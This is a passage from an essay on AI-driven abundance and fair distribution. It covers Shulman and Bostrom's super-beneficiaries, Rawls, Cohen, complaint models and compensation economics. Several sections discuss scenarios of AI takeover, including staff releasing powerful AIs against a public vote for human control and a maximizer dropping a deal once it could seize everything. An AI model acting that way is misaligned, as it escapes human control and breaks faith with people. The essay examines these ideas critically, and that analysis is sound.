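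The example also exposes a flaw in the logarithmic curve. The curve makes the first tiny amount of resources enormously valuable, so the maximizer always leaves Ruth something. But a real person needs a certain amount to stay alive. If that amount would do more good elsewhere, the maximizer leaves Ruth nothing.

Digital minds may never exist. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters. The median estimates were a 90% chance that conscious computer systems are possible in principle and a 65% chance that someone will create one by 2100. When respondents were asked to assume that the first such system is a machine-learning program built by 2040, their median estimates suggested that within five years digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Most respondents doubted that individual minds with more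 than a thousand times a human's capacity would contribute much to that total within ten years.

Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already take the subject seriously. But if the forecasts are roughly right, the near-term pressure on human resources would come more from the number of digital minds than from their individual efficiency. Shulman and Bostrom conflate the two by listing fast reproduction as a way to become a super-beneficiary, as noted in the commentary on their paper. The respondents also disagreed about whether digital minds would have good lives on balance. If their lives would be bad, a maximizer would not want to create them.

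A utilitarian could avoid the result by giving up the total view. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people." On such a view, the welfare of possible people is no reason to create them, and the original ten could keep their wealth. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version would leave us with no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. The commentary argues in reply that someone can think it neutral to create happy people without believing that an act is good only if it makes some particular person better off. This reply is fair, and it leaves room for a moderate view that would protect Ruth from a maximizer that aims to create people.

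It would not protect Ruth once someone else had created the digital minds. If a company fills the world with them for profit, their welfare counts from then on, whatever the maximizer thinks about creating them. The maximizer would divide 100,000 units among 36,800 people as before, and Ruth would again get 2.72 units.

Other moral theories also have trouble with large numbers of digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income paid equally to everyone. As the minds multiplied, the payment would shrink until humans could no longer live on it. The commentary points out that many countries give disabled people extra benefits without treating anyone else unfairly, so a state could pay humans more because they cost more to keep alive. An egalitarian can give that answer, but a maximizer can't, because it treats the high cost of keeping someone alive as a reason to spend the money on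 others.

### One ten-thousandth for humanity

Shulman and Bostrom draw the conclusion bluntly. Once super-beneficiaries exist, and assuming that everyone complies, a simple utilitarian view requires us to transfer all resources to them and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful." They don't recommend doing this. They compare three policies:

- Policy A gives all resources to humans.
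- Policy B gives all resources to super-beneficiaries.
- Policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

They estimate that policy C is about 99.99% as good as B from a total utilitarian point of view. It may also be more than 90% as good as A from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds would make the world so rich. They conclude that it makes sense to reduce the chances of both A and B to make C more likely.

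The first score assumes that super-beneficiaries get welfare in proportion to their resources, which is reasonable if they can always make more copies of themselves. If their returns diminish instead, C could even be the maximizer's first choice. In the example of Ruth and Omar, Ruth would get exactly 0.01% if Omar were 9,999 times as efficient as she is.

The second score is much less secure. Shulman and Bostrom never explain how they reach 90%, according to the same commentary, and the logarithmic curve does not support it. On that curve, cutting anyone's holdings to a ten-thousandth lowers their welfare by 9.2 units, however rich they are. For this loss to be only a tenth of what humans would gain under policy A, they would have to gain 92 units, which would take 10^40 times today's resources. On a curve that levels off, where *x*-fold growth brings a gain of 1 − 1/*x*, it would take only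 100,000 times today's resources. The 90% figure therefore depends on human welfare leveling off much faster than the logarithm does.

A maximizer might not choose an outcome in which everyone gains. According to the commentary, Bostrom suggested in earlier work that future technology could offer humans new, resource-intensive ways to reach very high well-being. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse raise the related possibility that very rich people could turn to whichever desires more resources can still satisfy, so people who now think a tiny share would be plenty may want more once they have it.

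Policy C would also leave humans as a group poorer than they are now unless resources grew at least 10,000-fold. In Drexler's thousandfold economy, their 0.01% would be a tenth of the world's present wealth. If resources grew a millionfold, they would have a hundred times what they have now.

Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether it would be permissible to reserve a share for humans once the digital minds existed and could make better use of it. They suggest testing such rules by applying them to humans in a similar position. If people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, societies would surely limit how many babies anyone could make, so similar limits on copying digital minds might be fair. They think protecting a share for humans could be a defensible practical compromise, even if the correct moral theory would rank some other arrangement higher. A maximizer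 would reject that compromise if its own theory ranked another arrangement higher.

### Reasons to compromise, and who can accept them

Shulman and Bostrom mention several reasons to favor policy C: people may be wrong about morality, they disagree about it, and they have to bargain with one another. All of these are good reasons for many people, but a maximizer can accept only some of them.

Suppose someone thinks total utilitarianism and an ordinary human-centered morality are equally likely to be true, and she scores each policy out of 100 on each theory. If policy A scores 0 on utilitarianism and 100 on the human-centered view, and policy B scores the reverse, each has an expected score of 50, while policy C has about 95. She would prefer B to C only if she were about 99.99% sure of utilitarianism.

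The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that 100 points on one theory matter as much as 100 points on the other. A total utilitarian could reply that a universe full of blissful minds matters far more than anything that counts on the human-centered view. If each utilitarian point were worth a million times as much as a human-centered one, the 0.01 points lost under C would outweigh the 90 points gained, even for someone who was only 1% confident in utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some ways of handling moral uncertainty lead to spending everything on super-beneficiaries, but they find it more plausible that we should set something aside for existing humans.

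A person who hedges between moral theories is no longer the kind of maximizer the abundance argument depends on. She picks the option that does best across several theories, even if it produces a smaller sum of welfare. But a maximizer that is unsure about a fact, such as whether a digital mind is conscious, can take that uncertainty into account and still aim only at the greatest expected sum.

A maximizer can also bargain without giving up its aim. Suppose it can fight for policy B, but humans will impose policy A if it loses. If it values C at 99.99 and winning at 100, it should fight only if it is more than 99.99% sure of winning. Humans who value C at 90 should fight for A only if they are more than 90% sure. Both sides therefore have strong reasons to settle, much as Drexler's rivals do. But the maximizer settles only because it can't safely get B, and if it could later take everything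 safely, it would have no reason of its own to keep the deal.

Forethought's essay discusses more generally when people with different moral views can make such deals. In one example, most people want an ordinary utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way while the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy, and each group would get nearly everything it wants. Some deals don't require dividing resources. People who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could build one society whose members are both blissful and wise.

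Bargaining works best when at least one side is easy to satisfy or the two sides want different things. If both sides want as many resources as possible, and each needs to use them in its own way, neither can gain much by trading. Two total utilitarians with different theories about which minds are happiest could be in this position, even though their views sound almost identical. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them on a vast scale unless people who do care hand over resources. Even a small chance that someone carries out such threats could cancel much of the benefit of bargaining.

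Pluralism is the simplest reason to choose policy C. Someone may care about total welfare and also think that humanity's survival, or people keeping what is theirs, matters for its own sake. Such a person resembles the slightly generous actors described by Bostrom and colleagues, and abundance lets her act on all of her values while sacrificing little of any.

A theory that counts only welfare can still include this kind of concern. Group prioritarianism gives less weight to each further unit of welfare that goes to a group that already has a lot in total. If the weighting follows a square root and super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient as humans, the best share for humans is 0.01%, the same as in policy C. With logarithmic weighting, it is about half. The theory protects humans because it does not maximize total welfare, and the amount of protection depends on a choice of weighting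 that is hard to justify independently.

### The charge that utilitarians would choose the machines

*Suicidal Compassion*, a guest essay published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, attacks this line of thought. It describes policy C as a future in which "AIs get the cosmos and humans get to live in a terrarium." According to the essay, the reserved share lets utilitarians avoid an unpopular conclusion without giving up the priorities that lead to it, and if they had to choose between humans and AIs, "they would almost certainly choose AIs."

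The essay's strongest point is that policy C may be impossible to deliver, because nobody has precise control over how AI develops. The real choice may therefore be between keeping humans safe and keeping open the chance of an enormously happy future. In the essay's example, the public votes to keep AI under human control, but utilitarians inside a company release powerful AIs anyway because they think human control would sacrifice too much future welfare.

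Suppose one option guarantees human survival but halves the welfare the future will contain, while another keeps all of that welfare but carries a 20% risk of human extinction. If digital minds would flourish either way, a strict maximizer could well take the risk. It would be more cautious if the AIs that wiped out humanity might also fail to create anything of value, which is a serious possibility. But it would then be trying to protect the future as a whole, and human survival would matter to it mostly as a means to that.

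The AI Frontiers essay is less convincing about actual people. It claims that a large fraction of those involved in AI development lean toward utilitarianism, and that this makes them a threat. As evidence, it cites an estimate by Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. It also lists two marriages and a shared house that connect AI company staff to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Such connections are weak evidence of what anyone would do when facing such a choice. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction, and that their ideal future may look more like policy C.

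Shulman and Bostrom have a reasonable reply to the essay's criticism. They present the transfer of all resources as what a simple utilitarian view implies, and then argue for making that outcome less likely. Their abstract warns that a naive way of respecting digital minds' interests "could be disastrous for humanity." The essay quotes their statement that total well-being would be much greater in a world populated by super-beneficiaries, but they don't go on to say that we should hand the world over. A share reserved for humans could also be much more comfortable than a terrarium if it came to a hundred times all the wealth humans have today.

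The AI Frontiers essay also criticizes two writers linked to Forethought for their openness to AI control. One of them, Tom Davidson, has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, but the essay acknowledges that he was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy. A year before the essay, Forethought had published MacAskill and Moorhouse's view that we should be highly uncertain about which theory of value is correct and should aim to give a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy. People who reason that way would have grounds to protect humans even when doing so would lower total welfare.

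This reply defends Shulman, Bostrom, MacAskill and Moorhouse by showing that they are not strict maximizers, or at least don't advise anyone to act like one. But it doesn't help the abundance argument, because the third premise is about what a maximizer would do, and the essay's description of that is close to correct. If the beings that can use resources best never run out of good uses for them, or if the maximizer can always make more such beings, no amount of wealth will lead it to leave humans as well off as they were.

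## Better off than what: the choice of baseline

A maximizer would sometimes choose an outcome that leaves everyone better off than today. Whether this answers the sacrifice objection depends on what we compare the outcome with, because a gain is always relative to some baseline.

Suppose Omar owns an AI company, Ruth does not, and each has 10 units of welfare before advanced AI arrives. A government must choose between two sets of laws about who profits from AI. Option X leaves Omar at 1,200 and Ruth at 11. Option Y leaves Omar at 600 and Ruth at 500. Both are Pareto improvements on the situation before advanced AI. Someone who maximizes total welfare chooses X, because its total is 1,211 rather than 1,100.

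The maximizer would split the wealth evenly if the government could divide it however it liked and Omar and Ruth would benefit equally from equal shares. The example assumes that at least one of these conditions fails. Perhaps Omar benefits far more from resources than Ruth does, or perhaps the government can only pick one set of laws and cannot adjust the results afterwards.

### Four baselines

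Suppose that without AI, ordinary progress would have brought both people to 15 by the same date, and that dividing the new wealth equally would bring both to 450. The table shows how far each person ends up above or below four baselines.

| Baseline | Omar under X | Ruth under X | Omar under Y | Ruth under Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life before AI | +1,190 | +1 | +590 | +490 |
| The same date without AI | +1,185 | −4 | +585 | +485 |
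| An equal share of the new wealth | +750 | −439 | +150 | +50 |
| The better option for that person | 0 | −489 | −600 | 0 |

Everyone gains from X only by comparison with life before AI. Drexler uses this baseline, which, helpfully, we can observe. But it counts improvements that would have happened anyway as gains from AI, and it takes people's present holdings for granted. In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) says that Rawls rejected this kind of baseline for the second reason. Property today is very unequal, partly through luck, and Rawls thought that measuring gains from there would carry old bargaining advantages into the new arrangement.

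The Khosla Ventures essay uses a world without AI as its baseline. This removes the false credit, but nobody can observe such a world, and "without AI" can also mean "without this company's AI". Lawyers face a similar problem when they work out damages. In *Baselines and Compensation*, Kamm (2003) imagines a driver who breaks a man's leg, making him miss a plane that then crashes. The man is worse off than he was before the injury but better off than if he had caught the plane. Kamm suggests that if the driver hit him to save him from the crash, we should compare his injury with the death he would have suffered, but not if the driver was merely careless.

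Kamm also considers a rescuer who saves a man whom someone else would have saved anyway. The man still has reason to thank his actual rescuer, and she asks why the same shouldn't hold for harm. If she is right, a company whose product costs Ruth her livelihood can't excuse itself by pointing out that a rival would have released the same product a month later.

Rawls prefers an equal share as the baseline. To measure gains from that baseline, someone has to estimate how much there would be to share, and Otsuka points out that Rawls himself thought such gains were largely impossible to estimate. The amount also depends heavily on how hard people would work if they all received the same.

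The last baseline is the best outcome each person could have had. Nobody can end up above it, so it can't show that everyone gains, but it measures how much each person gives up so that someone else can have more.

### The tradeoff between X and Y

Moving from 10 units each to X benefits both people, but the maximizer is choosing between X and Y, not between X and the past. Choosing X over Y gives Omar 600 more units and Ruth 489 fewer. Both options are on the part of the Pareto frontier that Rawls called the "conflict segment", where one group can gain only if another loses. Greater wealth moves the frontier outward, but the maximizer still has to choose a point on it and chooses the one with the largest sum.

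Rawls objects that utilitarianism could require "lesser life prospects for some" whenever others would gain more in total. By "lesser" he means less than those people would have under a different principle, not less than they had in the past. The people in his thought experiment are choosing principles for a whole society, so they compare what each principle would give them.

Rawls's treatment of a rival principle, restricted utility, makes this clearer. A society following that principle maximizes average welfare while guaranteeing everyone a decent minimum. As Otsuka explains, everyone can be better off under it than under equal division, yet Rawls still thought it was too much to ask of the less advantaged, because they would have had more under his own principle. So Ruth's extra unit under X would not have satisfied him.

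A defender of X can reply that Ruth has not lost 489 units, since she never had them. This reply has some force. If Y is possible only because the government takes wealth that rightfully belongs to Omar, Nozick would say that Y is the option that sacrifices someone. So Ruth's complaint assumes that Y is feasible and that Omar has no prior right to everything his systems produce. The defender has to assume either that Omar has this right or that people can complain only about losing what they already hold.

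### The Pareto argument for inequality

Rawls doesn't object to Omar having more than Ruth if the inequality benefits her too. The political theorist Brian Barry found a two-stage argument in this position, which Fisher and McClennen (2011) lay out in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited*. The first stage is that nobody deserves their talents or starting position, so people should begin with equal shares. The second is that insisting on equality would be irrational if an unequal arrangement would benefit everyone. If equal shares would give each person 450, both should prefer Y, which gives Omar 600 and Ruth 500.

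This does not support the maximizer's choice, though it sounds like the abundance argument, because X leaves Ruth far below 450. The argument would not justify X even if the equal starting point were the original 10 units. Fisher and McClennen stress that it justifies only the most equal of the efficient outcomes that benefit everyone. They say it would not justify a move that left one group with eight times as much as the other, and under X, Omar has 109 times as much as Ruth.

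It is harder to explain why society should stop at the most equal of these outcomes. Rawls imagines a society that starts from equality and gradually lowers taxes on high earners. At first everyone gains, because high earners produce more. Past some point, high earners can gain only at other people's expense, and Rawls thinks they should agree to stop there. Otsuka objects that nothing requires a society to move in small steps, or in that direction. From 10 units each, it could go straight to X, and both people would gain. Moving from X to Y would then take 600 units from Omar. Mutual advantage alone therefore can't settle the choice between X and Y.

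### Cohen's reply, and the owners of AI

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen attacked the Pareto argument in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality* (1995) by asking why people who begin as equals should not move to a better arrangement that keeps them equal. If Omar worked as hard as he does under Y and the same total could be divided evenly, he and Ruth would have 550 each. Both would be better off than at 450, and Ruth would be better off than under Y.

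Bertram (2009), in *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (2)*, explains that talented people, rather than any objective barrier, prevent the equal improvement by refusing to make the extra effort unless they are paid more than others. Cohen's earlier lectures, *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991), discuss a 1988 British tax cut that lowered the top rate from 60% to 40%. Its defenders said that the talented would produce more and that the poor would benefit. Cohen was willing to grant this, but replied that the poor benefit only because the better off would otherwise, in effect, "go on strike".

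Cohen was writing about people who produce a lot through skill, and he set aside returns on investment. His reply may be stronger against owners of AI systems. A surgeon who works longer hours gives up her evenings, and a reader's comment on Bertram's post quotes Cohen as accepting that harder work deserves more pay. But suppose Omar's data centers run themselves. If he threatens to leave half idle unless the law guarantees him 600, he isn't asking to be repaid for any effort. The only reason Ruth can't have 550 is that he would choose to leave them idle.

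Owners could answer that somebody had to pay for the data centers years before they earned anything, and that investors would have put their money elsewhere if they had expected only an equal share. Waiting and taking risks are burdens that a fair arrangement could pay people for bearing. That justifies some extra reward, but not necessarily as much as investors can hold out for.

Cohen also warned against taking an unequal structure as given. A public hospital may treat rich patients better in return for high fees and use the money to improve everyone's care. The poor benefit, but only because some patients were already rich. Similarly, taxes on Omar's profits might pay Ruth a comfortable income. That shows that his profits help her once he owns the systems, but not that she is better off than she would be if he didn't own them.

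Barry anticipated Cohen's objection. According to Fisher and McClennen, he argued that people have a basic right to choose their occupation, so society may not force the talented to work on equal terms. This is a good defense of a surgeon who would rather be a gardener, but a much weaker defense of a data center owner, because the government can tax his profits without making him do any job. Lloyd's defense in *Reciprocity Self Interest and Citizen Virtue in Justice as Fairness* covers investment as well as work. On Lloyd's reading, Rawls wanted a liberal society in which citizens may base such decisions on their own aims, and Cohen misunderstood this.

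Fisher and McClennen also argue that even if everyone could have 550, some further arrangement would make Omar better off and Ruth no worse off, so insisting on equality would still be irrational. But they don't show that such an arrangement must exist. If Omar's systems are already running at full capacity, paying him more may produce nothing extra.

### Comparing individual complaints

Nagel and Scanlon offer a different way to decide between X and Y, by comparing affected people's claims one against another. In *The Justification of Equality*, Thomas Nagel (1977) describes utilitarianism as a kind of majority rule over interests. Each person's interests get votes according to how large those interests are, and the larger total wins, so Omar wins with 600 units to Ruth's 489.

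Nagel imagines a parent with one healthy child and one disabled child. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Nagel supposes that the healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Parfit recounts in *Equality or Priority?* that Nagel still thinks it is more urgent to benefit the disabled child.

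Otsuka assigns numbers to the case. In the city, the healthy child has 20 units and the disabled child has 10. In the suburb, they have 25 and 6. The suburb has the higher total, 31 against 30, but the disabled child has the stronger claim to the city. Otsuka then imagines a single child with an even chance of turning out healthy or disabled. Now the parent should choose the suburb, which offers that child an expected 15.5 units rather than 15. The figures are the same in both cases, but the answer changes because in the first case one child loses so that the other can gain, and utilitarians give that fact no weight of its own.

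According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To apply this view, we need to measure the strength of each person's objection. Voorhoeve develops a simple version of the Complaint Model for this in *Should Losses Count?*. A person's complaint against an option is larger the worse off she would be under it, and the more she would lose compared with her best alternative. We then reject the option with the largest single complaint against it.

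If we measured only the loss, Omar would have the stronger complaint, because he loses 600 units under Y and Ruth loses 489 under X. Voorhoeve illustrates the greater importance of helping people who have less by taking the square root of each welfare level before subtracting. Ruth's complaint against X is then √500 − √11, or about 19.0, and Omar's complaint against Y is √1,200 − √600, or about 10.1. On this measure, the government should choose Y.

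The procedure doesn't always favor the person with less. If X gave Ruth 150 units instead of 11, her complaint would fall just below Omar's, and X would be acceptable even though she could have had 500. So a rich enough outcome can pass this test without being equal, provided the extra wealth reaches Ruth.

Growth that raises everyone's welfare by the same proportion makes no difference. If growth multiplies all the figures by 100, X gives Omar 120,000 and Ruth 1,100, and Y gives them 60,000 and 50,000. Both complaints become ten times as large, so Ruth's is still nearly twice Omar's.

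The test also has serious problems. It never adds complaints together, so the answer would be the same if a thousand owners each had to give up 600 units so that Ruth could have her 489. Many people would find that excessive, even if they would interrupt a football broadcast to rescue Jones.

Voorhoeve rejects the Complaint Model because of a different case. A disease is slowly destroying the health of 900 people around an island's coast, and a driver can bring the cure by either of two roads. By the first road, the waits run from 1 to 900 days, and the patient called Nine Hundred is treated last. By the second, Nine Hundred waits only 2 days and everyone else waits 2 days longer than by the first, so the waits run from 2 to 901 days. Nine Hundred has an enormous complaint against the first road, while everyone else has at most a small complaint against the second. Under the model, the driver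 should therefore take the second road, even though each wait, ranked from longest to shortest, is a day longer than the wait of the same rank by the first.

This is a good reason not to judge outcomes only by what each person could have had. But it does not answer the objection to X, because under Y the worse-off person has 500 units rather than 11, whoever that person is. The critic of X still has to assume, as utilitarians do, that we can compare one person's welfare with another's. The critic also has to assume that a unit matters more when it goes to someone who has less.

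### When everyone has enough

With the larger figures, Ruth prevails under the Complaint Model even though X would give her 110 times her original welfare. It is hard to feel that choosing X would sacrifice her. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the classic defense of this reaction in 1987, writing that if everyone had enough, "it would be of no moral consequence whether some had ..." (quoted in Hickey 2023, *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*).

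Even Cohen had some sympathy for the thought. He wrote that the socialists he had in mind objected to hardship and had "no strong opinion" about inequality between millionaires and billionaires. If AI made Ruth a millionaire and Omar a trillionaire, many self-described egalitarians might not mind.

Frankfurt's view can make X acceptable, but only if Ruth has enough, which is different from everyone gaining. In the original example, she goes from 10 units to 11. If 10 units meant a life of hunger, 11 probably does too. If 10 units were already enough, X is acceptable, but not because she gained a unit. The view also doesn't defend maximizing in general, since a maximizer would choose X just as readily if it left Ruth with 5.

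Critics reply that having enough can't be all that matters. Hickey contrasts a person who barely gets by with a billionaire who has everything she ever dreamed of. Both may be above the line, but the difference between them seems important. Liam Shields's response is that our reasons to help people weaken suddenly at the line but don't disappear. On this view, Ruth could still have a complaint at 1,100 units, though a much weaker one than at 11. Hickey favors adding an upper limit on what anyone may hold.

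Hickey illustrates how a guaranteed minimum can imply a limit on what anyone can have. If ten people share 30 units of resources and each is entitled to 2, nobody can have more than 12. But with 30,000 units and the same entitlements, one person could have 29,982, so the limit restricts people very little in a rich world. Someone who wants to limit Omar's wealth in an age of abundance needs a separate reason, such as its effect on Ruth's standing or political power.

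Frankfurt's defenders have to say how much is enough, and why the amount shouldn't rise as society gets richer. A person could have enough without a telephone in 1900, but today she would struggle to find work without one.

Some recent writing on AI suggests that unequal shares may be acceptable even without such a line, if everyone's wealth grows enormously. Suppose Omar is twice as rich as Ruth and both fortunes double every year. Ruth always has what Omar had a year earlier, though he stays twice as rich. Even if he is a thousand times as rich, she is only about ten years behind, so the inequality can begin to seem like a fairly short wait.

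This is an attractive way to think about steady growth, but it assumes that Ruth owns something that grows as fast as Omar's fortune. If she lives on her wages and has no savings, she has nothing to double. She also has to live long enough to catch up with his earlier self, and the doubling has to continue. Once the doubling stops, she remains a thousand times poorer than Omar for good. The suggestion also doesn't help to defend X, where her welfare rises by a tenth while his rises 120-fold.

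## Whether the losers are in fact compensated

If AI makes Omar enormously rich and takes away Ruth's livelihood, she will be worse off than she was before AI, which is even the most modest baseline, unless somebody compensates her. Omar could easily afford to compensate her. Economists have argued since the 1930s about how much it matters whether he does.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

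In the 1930s many economists doubted that they could recommend any policy scientifically, because the usual arguments added up different people's satisfactions and nobody knew how to measure these on one scale. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the attempt to taking a temperature with a huge collection of thermometers, each built differently. A Pareto improvement avoids this problem because there are no losses to weigh against the gains. But Pareto improvements are rare, because almost any reform changes prices, which helps buyers and hurts sellers or the reverse.

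Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor, another economist working in England, proposed a weaker test, called potential compensation. A reform passes if the winners gain enough to repay the losers in full and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and landowners poorer. According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Kaldor thought an economist only had to show that the rest of the community could make up the landowners' losses and still gain. Whether the landowners should get the money was "a political question".

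Hicks wrote that progress without compensation had left "a roll of victims", and he advised economists to consider each reform together with some way of compensating the people it hurt. But he denied that society always owes them compensation. He thought people who lose from an invention ought to have allowed for the risk, and that this was probably reason enough not to compensate them.

I. M. D. Little and Amartya Sen later objected that compensation doesn't help losers who never receive it. Little argued that we can't call a change an improvement without also judging the distribution it produces. Sen argued that if the winners pay, we can see that nobody has lost, so we don't need the compensation test. If they don't pay, it is hard to see why the losers should care that the winners could have. Vilfredo Pareto, after whom the Pareto improvement is named, seems to have held a similar view.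 Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) show that he wanted compensation to count only if it was actually paid.

A utilitarian has a separate reason to reject the test, because it compares sums of money. Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* points out that we can't assume a $100 benefit to one person exactly offsets a $100 cost to another. Suppose a reform gives $10,000 to Omar, who has $1 million, and takes $9,000 from Ruth, who has $10,000. It passes the test because Omar gains more money than Ruth loses. But if welfare is the logarithm of wealth, Omar gains about 0.01 units and Ruth loses 2.3, so a maximizer would reject the reform unless Omar actually compensated her.

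The test can also contradict itself, as Tibor Scitovsky discovered in 1941. Suppose Ruth and Omar would each rather own one apple tree and one pear tree than two trees of the same kind. Under the first policy, Ruth has two apple trees and Omar has one pear tree. Under the second, Ruth has one apple tree and Omar has two pear trees. If society moves from the first policy to the second, Omar could give Ruth his extra pear tree. He would be back where he started and she would have one of each, which she prefers to two apple trees, so the move passes the test. But the move back also passes, because Ruth could then give Omar her extra apple tree, so each policy counts as better than the other.

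Scitovsky's remedy was to require that a move pass the test and the reverse move fail it. Paul Samuelson wanted a stricter condition, that the new Pareto frontier lie entirely outside the old one. However the old policy's output was divided, some division of the new policy's output would then make everyone better off. If AI multiplied everything people want, the change would meet even Samuelson's condition. The contradiction could return if AI brought more of most things but less of others, such as privacy or satisfying work.

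Some defenders of the test argue that if society adopts every reform that passes, Ruth may lose from one but gain from the next nine, and so end up ahead in the long run without anyone paying her. That is reasonable for many small reforms that hurt different people each time, but much less convincing for a single change that permanently lowers the value of Ruth's work, because the later gains may keep going to the people who own the machines.

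### When AI could leave nobody worse off

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) argue that it is too easy for economists to say only that technology can make everybody better off. Economists also have to say how, and the answer depends on how well markets work and how much redistribution costs.

They begin with an ideal world in which people can insure themselves against AI before they know whether they will be workers or innovators. Suppose Ruth and Omar would each have 50 units of resources without AI. AI raises the total to 200, but whoever turns out to own the technology gets 190 and the other gets 10. If each has an even chance of being the owner, and welfare is the natural logarithm of resources, each can expect about 3.8 units of welfare with AI and 3.9 without it. Both would turn AI down, even though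 it doubles the total. But if they agree in advance to share equally, each can count on 4.6 with AI, and both would welcome it.

Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that paying the losers does what an ideal free market would have done through insurance, so it doesn't interfere with such a market. In reality nobody sells this insurance, for several reasons. Workers would have had to buy it before anyone took AI seriously, when it was still cheap. It is hard to write a contract about something nobody has invented yet. The natural sellers are the innovators, who know more about the risk than their customers do and would have little reason to innovate if they had signed away all their gains.

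This is a good reply to Hicks's remark about inventions, because it is harsh to blame Ruth for ignoring a risk she could not insure against. She could have bought shares in technology companies instead, but only if she had money to spare.

The second case is a world without such insurance, but with efficient markets and taxes that move money without waste. AI moves the Pareto frontier outward, so Ruth and Omar could go from 50 each to, say, 80 and 120. But the market may leave Ruth at 10, and only a transfer gets her to 80. Korinek and Stiglitz say that without a transfer it is rational for workers to resist the technology, as the Luddites did in opposing textile machines in England. They also mention experiments in which people reject a division they find unfair, even though they get nothing if they refuse. Owners who need workers' consent may therefore have to offer Ruth well over 50.

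In the third case, redistribution is costly. Ruth needs 40 units to get back to 50. If half the money is lost in the transfer, perhaps because Omar works less or hides his income, the government has to take 80 from him, which leaves him with 110. If 80% is lost, the government would have to take 200, which is more than he has. No tax can then fully compensate her, and AI is not even a potential Pareto improvement.

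Abundance helps a great deal in this case. If AI gave Omar 19,000 units instead of 190, the government could waste 99% of what it took and still make up Ruth's loss. It would need to take 4,000 units, leaving Omar with 15,000. Korinek and Stiglitz can't entirely rule out that redistribution would cost too much, though they think it unlikely. In slides for a talk a few months earlier, *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (2017), they wrote that the distortions from redistribution are "almost surely" small enough.

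They are more skeptical of the idea that workers should wait for the benefits to trickle down. The benefits may have reached workers that way in the Industrial Revolution, but a generation may have suffered first, and workers later gained partly because the state paid for their education. Owners of very capable machines would have less reason to support such spending. Workers may also doubt innovators who promise to help once they are rich enough but keep saying they aren't rich enough yet.

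In the fourth and bleakest case, markets work so badly that a better technology can move the frontier inward, and even costless transfers can't spare everyone a loss. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of farming before the Great Depression. Better methods drove down crop prices and farmers' incomes. Many farmers needed to move to the cities, but their farms had lost value and they couldn't borrow. They also stopped buying manufactured goods, so city workers suffered too. Korinek and Stiglitz include this case as a warning about innovation in general and don't say that AI fits it.

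Even in the better cases, their conclusion is weaker than the abundance argument needs. They admit that if we count every person, clear Pareto improvements are very hard to find, since an innovation usually ruins at least one competitor. So they look at broad groups such as workers and entrepreneurs. That makes sense for economic policy, but the sacrifice objection is about individuals. Workers as a group can gain while Ruth loses, and telling her that other workers gained more than she lost is the kind of answer Rawls and Nozick reject.

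### Taxing land and windfalls

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that when machines replace workers, some of the gains go to people who did nothing to earn them, and that governments can tax those gains without shrinking the economy.

Suppose output is the square root of land times labor, and a country has 100 units of land and 100 workers. Output is 100, and in a competitive market the workers and the landowners get 50 each. Then 300 machines are added, each of which does the work of one worker. Output doubles to 200, but wages fall by half because labor is more plentiful. The human workers together get 25, the machine owners get 75, and the landowners get 100.

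The landowners' income has doubled, although they own the same land. If the government takes 25 from them and gives it to the workers, the workers are back at 50 and the landowners still have 75. The tax doesn't reduce output, because the amount of land is fixed.

The result behind this is more general. Let *H* be human labor, *M* machine labor and *K* the other input, and suppose that doubling all the inputs doubles output. If one more machine arrives, then

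(*H* + *M*) × (change in the wage) + *K* × (change in the return on *K*) = 0.

The first term is what existing labor loses, and the second is the equal amount that owners of the other input gain. The machine's own contribution to output is additional. In the example, landowners gain 50, half of it from human workers and half from machines, whose pay also falls as more of them arrive.

Workers do better if the other input is something people can build, such as factories, because high profits then attract investment. If the number of factories also grows to 400, output reaches 400 and the wage returns to its old level. Workers earn 50 in total, as before, though this is now an eighth of the economy instead of half. They could still lose as consumers, because land for housing stays scarce. Korinek and Stiglitz imagine rich people taking the best locations in a city while workers move to the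 edge and spend more time commuting.

But a tax on factories does more harm than a tax on land, because investors can respond by building fewer factories. Korinek and Stiglitz make an exception for factories that already existed when the windfall arrived, though they concede that it may be hard to tell old capital from new. Investors who expected such a tax might also have built less. Data centers are mostly new and more are being built, so they look more like factories than like land. The land under them is a better target for a tax, and so are profits from market power. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that Bill Gates would have invested or innovated much less if he had known the government would take half of everything he made above $10 billion.

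Where direct redistribution isn't possible, they suggest changing other rules. Shorter patents would let competitors copy an invention sooner and bring prices down. Longer patents would encourage more inventions that replace workers, but a tax on capital could compensate those workers if it didn't discourage too much investment.

### Wages after AGI

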